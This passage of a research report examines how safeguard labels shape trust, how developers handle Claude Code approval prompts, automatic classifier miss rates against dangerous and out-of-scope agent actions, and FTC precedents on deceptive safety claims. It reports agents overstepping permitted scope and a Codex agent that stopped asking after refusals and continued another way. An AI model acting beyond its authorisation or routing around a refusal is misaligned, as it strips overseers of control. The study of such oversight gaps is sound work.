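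The seals did raise people's sense that they understood the adviser, and the difference between the verified FinBot and the one without information was significant. The questionnaire measured whether people thought they had an idea of how the system worked, but not whether that idea was right. Presumably few of them knew how to verify a neural network, so "formally verified" may have made them feel informed without telling them much. For a developer, this could be worse than a small rise in trust, because people who think they already understand a safeguard have less reason to read its documentation. The experiment did not examine whether feeling informed leads people to read less.

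### After the investment fails

Midway through the experiment, half the participants learned that their adviser had earned 10% a year over five imaginary years, and the other half learned that it had lost 3% a year. Both versions gave the market as one of the reasons. Ratings of dependability, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. This single outcome, partly due to luck, affected participants far more than a certificate or a proof did.

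Tausch and colleagues had expected trust in the certified and verified advisers to fall more after a failure than trust in the others, because a seal raises expectations. The fall in trust did vary somewhat among the four advisers (p = 0.038), but no two differed significantly in pairwise comparisons. If any adviser lost the most trust, it was probably the human. Mistrust and dependability showed no such variation.

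A newer experiment seems to have found the effect that the robo-advisor experiment tested for. According to a summary by the AI vendor OwnYourAI, people's trust in an unreliable system falls more sharply when the system is certified, because they expected more of it. The two results are compatible, since the seals in the robo-advisor experiment had not raised trust and there was little extra trust to lose after a failure.

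### Seals that people want and misread

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) points out that users often can't judge the reliability, safety or fairness of an AI product for themselves. A seal from an outside auditor could therefore help them. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, representative of the population in age and gender, and found that they liked the idea. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced a real Swiss label for digital services, based on an audit of 35 criteria, and asked for the ratings again as if the AI had earned it.

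Trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 in the high-stakes cases and from 66.7 to 73.3 in the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI also rose, by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. The label's real effect is probably smaller. The same people gave both ratings, with a series of questions about the label in between, and could easily guess which way the second rating was supposed to go. No comparison group rated the AI twice without seeing a label.

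*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment in which seals generally left trust in an AI system unchanged, but increased it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants wanted verification most, although they understood seals for formal verification least. Formal verification is the strongest kind of claim, but buyers may reward the word without being able to tell whether a proof supports it.

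People also read meanings into a label that its official definitions don't cover. Before their survey, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the label's four headings. Eleven found that the official definition of "security" covered what they had in mind, but only two found this for "fair user interaction". One interviewee admitted not really reading such messages: "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah." Others worried that a label without an accuracy figure could produce blind trust.

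Seals on shopping websites had the same effect in the 1990s. According to Tausch and colleagues, Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that the WebTrust seal raised shoppers' expectations of the quality of the goods, although it covered only the seller's business and security practices. Later studies found that web users relied on such seals too much and misinterpreted them. Taking a working veto as a sign of good judgment would be a similar mistake.

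### Sixteen practitioners and a coloured label

*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) is the smallest of these studies, but its participants are the most similar to people who use developer tools. The researchers interviewed 16 practitioners, including software developers, a cloud engineer and the head of an AI start-up. Eleven had at least basic experience of building machine-learning models. The researchers showed the participants prototype labels for image-recognition models, with coloured grades for qualities such as accuracy, robustness and energy use, in the style of the EU's labels for washing machines.

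Technical experience did not prevent misreadings. On these labels, "robustness" meant resistance to deliberately altered inputs, but an engineer at an IT company took it to mean "that the model hallucinates very little". The cloud engineer asked, "what does it mean for me when it is green?" A user could ask the same of a dashboard that shows "governed" when nobody has loaded any rules. The start-up's head said he would rather test models himself than rely on a label, but one software developer liked the label because it would let him decide immediately and save a lot of time.

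The labels also changed what the interviewees talked about. When they first described what they needed from AI, they focused on the quality of its predictions. After seeing the labels, they mentioned energy use and accuracy 20 times each. If a trust score has the same effect, developers could ask how high the score is before they ask whether it predicts anything.

Five of the 16 participants had worked with at least one of the researchers, and people who volunteer for an interview about AI labels are probably interested in the subject. No participant had to rely on a label to make a decision. The study shows that technical people can misread a technical word, but not how often they do or how it affects them.

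### From a trusting attitude to accepting wrong advice

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tracked both trust and behaviour, so it bears on whether any extra trust created by a label leads to mistakes. Each participant solved 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant. Sixty lay people answered school science questions, and 20 medical doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms. For each problem, participants decided alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and then made a final decision. Afterwards, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

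The analysis used cases where a person had initially disagreed with the AI. Over-reliance was the share of the AI's wrong answers that people switched to, and under-reliance was the share of its right answers that they rejected. Trust at the start of a problem correlated with over-reliance at 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task, and with under-reliance at −0.74 to −0.90. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

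The correlations make the link look stronger than it is for any one person, because Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust level and correlated the groups' averages, which removes most of the variation between individuals. Suppose people accept 10% of wrong answers at a trust level of 2, 15% at 5 and 20% at 8. The averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation is 1, even though people at a trust level of 8 still reject four in five wrong answers. The researchers also didn't assign people to a level of trust. Someone who knows little medicine or science may both trust the AI more and be less able to catch its errors.

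A German simulator study gives better evidence that trust affects behavior. Körber and colleagues, as described by Singer and Jenness, gave drivers introductory material that either promoted or lowered trust in an automated car. Drivers given the trust-promoting material spent more time looking at another task, reacted more slowly in an emergency and were more likely to crash. The material was a whole introduction, so a single word would presumably have less effect.

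Srinivasan and Thomason also tested ways to correct extreme trust, two of which bear on labels. When a participant's trust was low, the software displayed "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds, although no extra thinking took place. This false description did little to reduce inappropriate reliance and did not make decisions more accurate. When trust was high, a short text explaining why the particular answer might be wrong cut over-reliance by 10–23%. A plain ten-second pause also helped. Specific words at the moment of decision thus had a clearer effect than a vague message about the system, at least in an experiment where participants learned the right answer every time. Developers seldom get that feedback on a tool call they have approved.

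### Why the results differ

"Autopilot" changed people's answers a great deal and "formally verified" hardly at all, perhaps partly because "Autopilot" is more familiar. Most people have an idea of what an autopilot does, whereas formal verification is a specialist's term, and Tausch and colleagues think their participants may not have grasped its importance. "Veto", "council" and "democratic" are more like "Autopilot", because they are familiar words that suggest who is in control. The weak results for "formally verified" are therefore little reason to think governance labels have no effect. Programmers might discount such words as marketing, but the experiments were on consumers and can't show whether they do.

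The studies also differed in what information accompanied the name or label. The telephone interviewers gave only a name. FinBot's seals came with a sentence on what they did not ensure, and had no significant effect on trust. Every participant who saw a seal also saw that sentence, so the experiment can't show what effect the seals would have had alone. The AutonoDrive training stated every limitation, and the drivers still overestimated the car. A caveat may not be enough unless it is as prominent as the claim it qualifies.

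The effect of stakes is hard to assess. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that labels matter more when the stakes are high, since trust rose by 9.1 points in the high-stakes cases and 6.6 in the low-stakes ones. But trust in the low-stakes cases started higher and had less room to rise. As a share of the remaining distance to 100, the gains were nearly the same, at 18% for high stakes and 20% for low stakes. Imaginary stakes may also be too weak to matter. As Tausch and colleagues acknowledge, participants in the robo-advisor experiment could not lose any money.

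Wischnewski and colleagues proposed another explanation for their own result, a tipping point above which people trust a product enough that a label adds nothing. This fits the other studies poorly, because the Swiss participants' trust in low-stakes AI was already fairly high and still rose, while trust in FinBot was moderate and did not rise.

The results probably depend most on what the researchers measured. Labels changed stated beliefs more readily than actions. In the driving experiment, the two groups held very different beliefs about collisions but differed less in where they kept their hands, and their reactions to the sudden handover did not differ significantly. Actions also depend on habit, time pressure and the situation, and dangerous moments are rare, so an experiment needs many more people to detect an effect on behaviour. Studies that measure only opinions will therefore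 tend to overstate a label's effect, while small studies of behaviour will often miss a real one.

### An experiment on developers

None of these studies varied the name of a safeguard while programmers supervised an AI agent. Such an experiment would be fairly simple to build. Researchers have already tested how 1,053 people handle a dangerous command, so a study of that size is realistic.

The participants would be working programmers who already use coding agents. Each would supervise the same agent on the same copy of a project and approve or reject its tool calls. Ten of the 60 calls would be dangerous, such as a command that deletes a folder outside the project. A safeguard would stop five of these and pass the other five to the programmer. Half the participants, chosen at random, would see the safeguard called the "Safety Council" and its refusals described as vetoes. The rest would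 see it called a "second-model check" that blocks calls. The code, colours and text length would be the same for both groups, which would avoid the main weakness of the AutonoDrive experiment.

The main result would be the share of the five remaining dangerous calls that each programmer approves. The software would also record which calls the programmers opened and read, how long they took, and whether they overrode a correct block. At the end, the programmers would estimate how many of 100 dangerous calls the safeguard would stop, since asking earlier would put them on their guard. Comparing their estimates with the true rate would show how accurate their beliefs were, and the reading times would show whether those beliefs had affected their work.

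Two further variations would make the result more useful. The first would show some participants a sentence directly beside the name, such as "stopped 5 of 10 dangerous calls in testing", and give others the same sentence only in the documentation, to test whether a prominent caveat cancels the label's effect. Existing studies have not settled this. The second would give some participants a better safeguard that stops nine of the ten calls, so that reading less could be a reasonable way to save time. It would be worrying if people who saw the name "Safety Council" read equally little whether the safeguard stopped nine calls or five.

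An experiment would have to pay participants a bonus for finishing early and deduct money for each dangerous call they approved, to reproduce the ordinary conflict between speed and care. The bonus would be needed because participants would otherwise read everything, and the deduction would give them a reason to read at all.

The number of participants needed depends on the size of the effect. Suppose programmers approve 30% of the dangerous calls under the plain name and 40% under the label. If each person faced only one such call, the experiment would need about 350 people per name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.1². If each person faced five calls, with a correlation of 0.3 between one person's decisions, it would need about 155 per name. The driving experiment had about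 45. A full version with both variations would need several times as many people, especially to test whether the label's effect depends on the caveat or on the quality of the safeguard.

The experiment should also run over several sessions, most of them without any dangerous calls, because uneventful use made the DriveAssist drivers overconfident. It should test more than one governance word, too. In the telephone survey, four of the five names differed little in their effect, so researchers who left out "Autopilot" might have concluded that names hardly matter.

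## How developers use approval prompts and other safeguards at work

An approval prompt is a true veto, because the agent waits for an answer and a refusal stops the action. It is also the most common veto in coding agents, so developers have far more experience with it than with any "council". Its protection depends on how often developers refuse the requests they should refuse.

### Approvals in Claude Code

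Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or modified a file. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93% of these prompts. Five months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after many requests. That is plausible, but an approval rate can't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The comparison with plans has a similar weakness. A developer may reject a safe plan because it is clumsy, but there is little to object to in a request to run the tests.

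The approval rate also leaves out every action that ran without a prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't specify whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. The two kinds of rule are nearly equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. A developer who writes either kind gives up the chance to reject most later commands before they run. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

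Users rely more on automatic approval as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by the time they had reached 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which could be a better use of their attention. Unlike a veto, though, an interruption can come after the action it was meant to stop.

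Logs of real sessions also suggest that developers focus on results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but objected to its output in about 46%, as classified by a language model. They were early adopters, and objecting to output helps only with mistakes that are visible in the output.

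Approval prompts sometimes fail because they contain too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage and other file problems involving agents, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows the agent to run whatever code the script contains, so even an attentive user can't judge the request well without knowing what that code does.

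### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

Researchers need to know which requests are dangerous to measure how often people refuse them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, used Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command never caused any damage.

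The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The share they stopped fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated classifier, a language model that judges whether an action should run, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so giving both a veto would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone. The simplest way to calculate the effect of combining reviewers assumes that their errors are independent. If that had been true here, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. Approval by a quorum, which Microsoft's toolkit offers, would also add little if every approver approves requests out of habit.

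The testers were not working in their own codebases and had nothing at stake. Developers whose customer database is at risk may well read prompts more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful, if it had any effect. The decline over a session is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may simply have worked faster.

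Anthropic was also defending a product change, since it published the result while making the classifier the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. These weaknesses are unlikely to reverse the ranking for obviously dangerous commands, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide. But they are good reasons not to treat 13.6% as the rate at which working developers stop such commands.

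Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. A model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, and if people keep manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain serious harm more often even if both safeguards were equally good.

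People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60% of these. They faced only 18 prompts, which described each action in plain language, and supervising was their only task.

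Another group in the same experiment first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask", which postpones the decision until the next prompt, for 114 of 140 rules. This group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions, and most of the rest went through because a participant had approved them.

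### Miss rates for an automatic reviewer

Anthropic calls the mode that uses the classifier "auto mode". It became the default for new sessions on several paid plans in August, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in it by November. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the user gets approval prompts again.

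Unlike the makers of the governance tools described earlier, Anthropic has published how often its safeguard fails. The March figures came from 52 dangerous actions that agents attempted in employees' real sessions and from 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later tested the classifier with artificial attacks, before and after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the project it protects.

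| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 actions from real sessions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, before and after the changes | 12%, then 7% |
| Commands from the 1,053-person test | 11% |

The classifier's miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August don't show that it improved, because the tests required different judgments. In the 52 real cases, an agent had gone too far while doing its task, so the classifier had to determine what the user had permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but interpreted something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. The vendor's commands were clearly dangerous and had replaced the real request, so they presumably required less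 of this judgment. Anthropic had also changed the classifier between the tests.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only about nine misses, which gives a 95% range of roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Anthropic deliberately accepted more danger in the classifier's design in return for fewer interruptions. A quick first stage missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one blocks, which cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic published both rates, so developers can see the trade-off.

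Anthropic also published advice consistent with these numbers. Its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended isolated environments because the classifier reduces risk but does not eliminate it. In March, the company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. In August, it repeated that users should review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is sound only if users read more closely than the testers did.

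An independent test found much higher miss rates. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code 128 operations tasks with deliberately ambiguous requests. Of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, the products' automatic checkers approved 54% in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code. The Claude Code figure is 13 of 24 actions, and two repeat runs on the same 24 gave 10 and 16 misses, so a single run can be misleading.

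In most cases, the checkers had no way to know the rule that an action broke. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permitted deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention that limit. Of 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the information the agent had retrieved. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67% to 8%, and it also blocked fewer permitted actions. A miss rate therefore depends on the instructions people give as well as on the checker. Yang and colleagues want anyone who reports a miss rate to state what the requests specified and what the checker could see.

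### What developers say they check

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Their most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. This included 21% who did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services.

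Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't clearly more careful about approving the agent's actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that chance could explain. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70%, against 43%), even after the researchers adjusted for how much they used agents. Perhaps they rely on watching the agent and stepping in. If knowing the risks doesn't make developers check more, a warning beside a governance label may inform them without changing what they approve.

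Developers reported these habits themselves, and approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it can be reasonable. Those who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands unread.

A second survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them, and 21% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The share who reported reading carefully is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, although the people and tasks differed. Some people may read carefully but miss the danger, and others may overstate how carefully they read.

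The same survey has the most direct evidence that developers are less cautious when they trust a safeguard. About 55% said they were more likely to grant permission when safeguards constrained risky actions, which is sensible if the safeguards work. But the question was about safeguards in general, so the answers don't show whether a "veto" would reassure people more than a "check".

One of the 18 practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from Codex. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the refusals. The word "veto" obscures the difference between blocking a single tool call, which is all a veto over that call does, and ruling out the whole approach, which is often what people mean when they say no.

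Developers also write prohibitions, such as "never commit secrets", into the instruction files that agents read. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared such rules with Claude Code's built-in controls. An automatic classifier matched 16.6% of the rules to a control that could enforce them, and human annotators judged that figure too high. For example, no permission rule can inspect a file's contents for secrets, so that prohibition works only if the agent follows it.

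### Badges, scores and stars

Developers had to judge software by small public signals long before coding agents existed. Many projects display badges, little images with messages such as "build passing". *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding* (Trockman, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) found badges on 46% of 294,941 packages from npm, a large registry of JavaScript code.

Badges backed by an automatic test were mostly reliable. Packages that displayed their test coverage tended to have more tests, and those with a badge for outdated components tended to keep their components more up to date. Badges that only state an intention were less reliable, since anyone can easily add one. A "governed by" badge would also only state an intention, unless a test could remove it.

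In a small survey, project maintainers, who display the badges, were more likely than outside contributors to consider them a sign of quality (88% of 32 maintainers, compared with 53% of 57 contributors). Most of the contributors said badges didn't affect their decision to help a project, though some suspected an unconscious influence.

Automatic tests can mislead too. The OpenSSF Scorecard rates projects' security practices from 0 to 10. *Assumptions to Evidence* (2025) found that, for some practices, the tool used to give a 10 to projects that had nothing to check, though it has since improved. Microsoft's "governed" dashboard has the same fault.

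Only one of these studies changed a signal at random and recorded what developers did. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, arranged extra GitHub stars, which work like "likes", for 100 of 622 new Python packages. Most of the 100 gained about 19 stars, and 25 gained about 69. In a second experiment, they raised the typical download count of other packages from about 20 to 100. Three months later, neither change had a detectable effect on downloads. The increases were modest, and a star indicates popularity rather than safety, but the result is a reason not to assume that developers follow every signal they see.

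No study here varied the word used for a safeguard, so none can show whether the wording changed anyone's behaviour. Claude Code's usage data come close to allowing such a test, because the mode without permission checks has "dangerously" in its name on the command line but is called `bypassPermissions` in the settings. However, Anthropic doesn't separate the sessions by the name the user saw, so the data don't show how many people, if any, the warning deterred.

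## What the law requires of claims about safeguards

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers whether a claim is likely to mislead people and doesn't have to show that it misled anyone. No study has shown that calling a safeguard a "veto" changes what developers approve, but the FTC may not need that evidence. None of the cases below concerns a governance label on a developer tool, so applying them to one is an inference.

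### The test for deception

The FTC still uses the test for deception that it set out in a policy statement (FTC, 1983). A claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choice or use of a product. The agency presumes that express claims and claims about a product's safety or performance are material, so someone who advertises a safeguard would find it hard to argue that the claim didn't matter to buyers.

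The FTC judges an advertisement by its "net impression," a standard it restated in FTC (2016). Accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may glance only at the headline. A seller who makes first contact with a buyer through a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

Where a disclaimer appears could matter for Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. The launch announcement calls the central package a "kernel", and the correction is in the README. A developer who installs the toolkit will probably see the README, which counts in Microsoft's favour, but a disclaimer in one document doesn't automatically correct a misleading impression from another.

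Sellers also need evidence before they make a claim. Under a second policy statement, from the FTC (1984), anyone who advertises an objective claim implies that they have a reasonable basis for it. Making the claim without one is therefore deceptive, even if the claim turns out to be true. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have those tests. More generally, the evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim would do, the cost of testing it, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

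The AEGIS website's claim that its Skeptic agent detects groupthink is objective and would be easy to test. The developer could plant a serious mistake in each of 100 proposals and count how often the Skeptic objects when the other agents agree.

### Vague praise and checkable claims

The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. A seller also isn't responsible for every foolish misreading. For example, the FTC says that calling a pastry Danish is not deceptive just because a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A developer who thought that LLM Council's "chairman" held an office would be making the same kind of mistake.

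Context can make puffery misleading. A company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle" argued that nobody takes such a phrase literally. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. Similarly, a word like "board" could be misleading beside the slogan "Not advice. Enforcement." but harmless beside a plain list of steps.

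One practical way to tell whether a claim is checkable is to ask what observation would prove it false. It's hard to think of one for "collective wisdom". "Production-ready", as ruvnet describes ruflo, is borderline because it is vague but at least implies that the main features work. Microsoft's statement that a package "ensures zero policy violations" during training is checkable, since a single violation would disprove it. The message "Consensus reached and validated" is also checkable, and the Consensus Builder script prints it whether or not any agents have agreed.

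### Developers as the audience and free tools as the product

When a seller addresses a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. It would judge a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. This standard helps sellers of developer tools when they use a word like "queen", which programmers are less likely than the general public to take literally. It hurts them when they use technical words such as "Byzantine" and "fail-closed", because programmers give those words a more exact meaning.

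The FTC considers whether people have other sources for the missing information, and it is more reluctant to act when a product is cheap, frequently bought and easy to evaluate. A seller might therefore argue that developers can read the source code. Developers can easily verify whether a refusal stops a tool call, but the argument is much weaker for a check that depends on a language model's judgment, because they cannot find its miss rate by reading code.

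Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce", which can include offering a free product. Two of the cases below involve products with free versions, but both companies also sold something. A volunteer who shares a weekend project may have no commercial interest. To decide whether speech is commercial, the FTC refers to factors from a 1988 case about a tobacco company, including the speaker's economic motive. A company that gives away a toolkit to attract customers to its paid services probably has that motive.

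### Zoom and a term with an accepted meaning

From at least June 2016, Zoom told users that its video meetings had end-to-end encryption, which means only the participants can decrypt them. Users who moved the cursor over a green padlock saw a message saying so. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc.*, Zoom's servers held the keys to every meeting except those that customers hosted on their own servers, so the company could have accessed the content. Zoom also advertised 256-bit encryption keys but used 128-bit ones.

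When Zoom apologised in April 2020, it said it had never intended to deceive customers but admitted a "discrepancy between the commonly accepted definition" of end-to-end encryption and its own use of the term. The FTC's test concerns a claim's effect on its audience, so a claim can be deceptive even if the company didn't intend to deceive. Tool makers who give an established security term their own meaning run the same risk.

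The Zoom case is a useful precedent for tools sold to companies, because about 88% of Zoom's 600,000 paying customers in July 2019 were businesses with ten or fewer employees. Commissioner Rohit Chopra noted that small businesses often have no security staff and have to rely on what sellers tell them.

The settlement barred Zoom from misrepresenting its security and required a security programme, with outside assessments every two years for 20 years. It did not require Zoom to pay anything. In a dissent printed in the FTC's *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), Chopra objected that the order did nothing for the small businesses that had relied on Zoom's claims. The majority replied that seeking more would probably have meant a long court fight for relief that a judge was unlikely to grant. The FTC (2021) made the order final by three votes to two.

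### Evolv and the other side of a detection rate

Evolv Technologies makes scanners that look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and hospitals. The FTC alleged that the company advertised its scanners as detecting all weapons while ignoring harmless items. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

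A safeguard that reviews tool calls has the same trade-off between misses and wrongful blocks. Its maker could truthfully advertise a low miss rate at one setting and few wrongful blocks at another, and still mislead a buyer who expects both at the same setting.

Evolv also cited a test by "a trusted, fully independent third party". The complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), alleges that Evolv helped design the test and worked with the testers to remove unfavourable information from their report. An outside evaluation of an agent safeguard would be misleading for the same reason if the vendor chose the attacks and edited the results without saying so.

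The court order of December 5, 2024, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), allows Evolv to make claims about its products' performance only if the claims are not misleading and rest on evidence that professionals in the field accept as reliable. This requirement covers implied claims, including those made "through the use of a product name". The order also gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The order binds only Evolv and people working with it, but the clause on names shows that the FTC thinks a company can make a performance claim through a product's name.

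The order included no refunds for past payments. Ferguson explains that since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC can use this type of lawsuit only to control future conduct, not to recover money for past deception. The company did agree to pay investors $15 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Tech Firm Evolv Settles Investor Claims for $15 Million* (2026). Their claims included allegations that it had misled the market about its main product and its testing. Investor claims like these aren't available against an individual who publishes a free package.

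### Workado and a number from the wrong test

Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98.3% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* alleges that the company had neither built nor tested the model behind it. Students in Norway had trained the model on research abstracts as part of an undergraduate thesis, then released it as open source with their test results.

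Workado took its figure from the students' results for academic text, although it sold the tool mainly for marketing text. On non-academic text, the students' model was at most 74.5% accurate and detected only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

A vendor of agent safeguards could easily repeat this mistake. In March, Anthropic published two miss rates for Claude Code's classifier, and the one from artificial attacks was much lower than the one from real sessions. A company that advertised only the lower figure as a general miss rate would be making a claim that the measurement, though real, doesn't support.

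The case also shows that the FTC can act on claims about a free product, at least when the provider runs a business. The complaint covers advertising from November 2022, ten months before Workado offered a paid version of the detector. The proposed order, described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), barred the company from making claims about effectiveness without reliable evidence. It also required Workado to post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. The FTC approved the final order 3–0.

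### California and the name "Autopilot"

The closest case about a name began in November 2023, when the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that Tesla's use of both terms was misleading and violated state law. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California.

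The California DMV announced on December 16, in *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), that it had adopted these findings but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect. According to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025), Tesla could stop using the name or confirm that its cars could operate without a person actively monitoring them.

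The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reported on February 17 that Tesla had avoided the suspension by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", and the DMV accepted that this made the need for supervision clear. Similarly, a tool maker could call a group of models an "advisory council" if the group's votes don't stop anything.

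Tesla still rejects the finding and has asked the Superior Court of California to overturn it, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that Tesla's lawyers argued in a complaint dated February 13 that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled the company a false advertiser. Tesla had earlier pointed out that no customer had complained about the name.

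A lack of complaints is weak evidence that a name is harmless, since people who overestimate a system may never discover their mistake. The telephone survey of what drivers inferred from the name is more relevant, though it measured only opinions.

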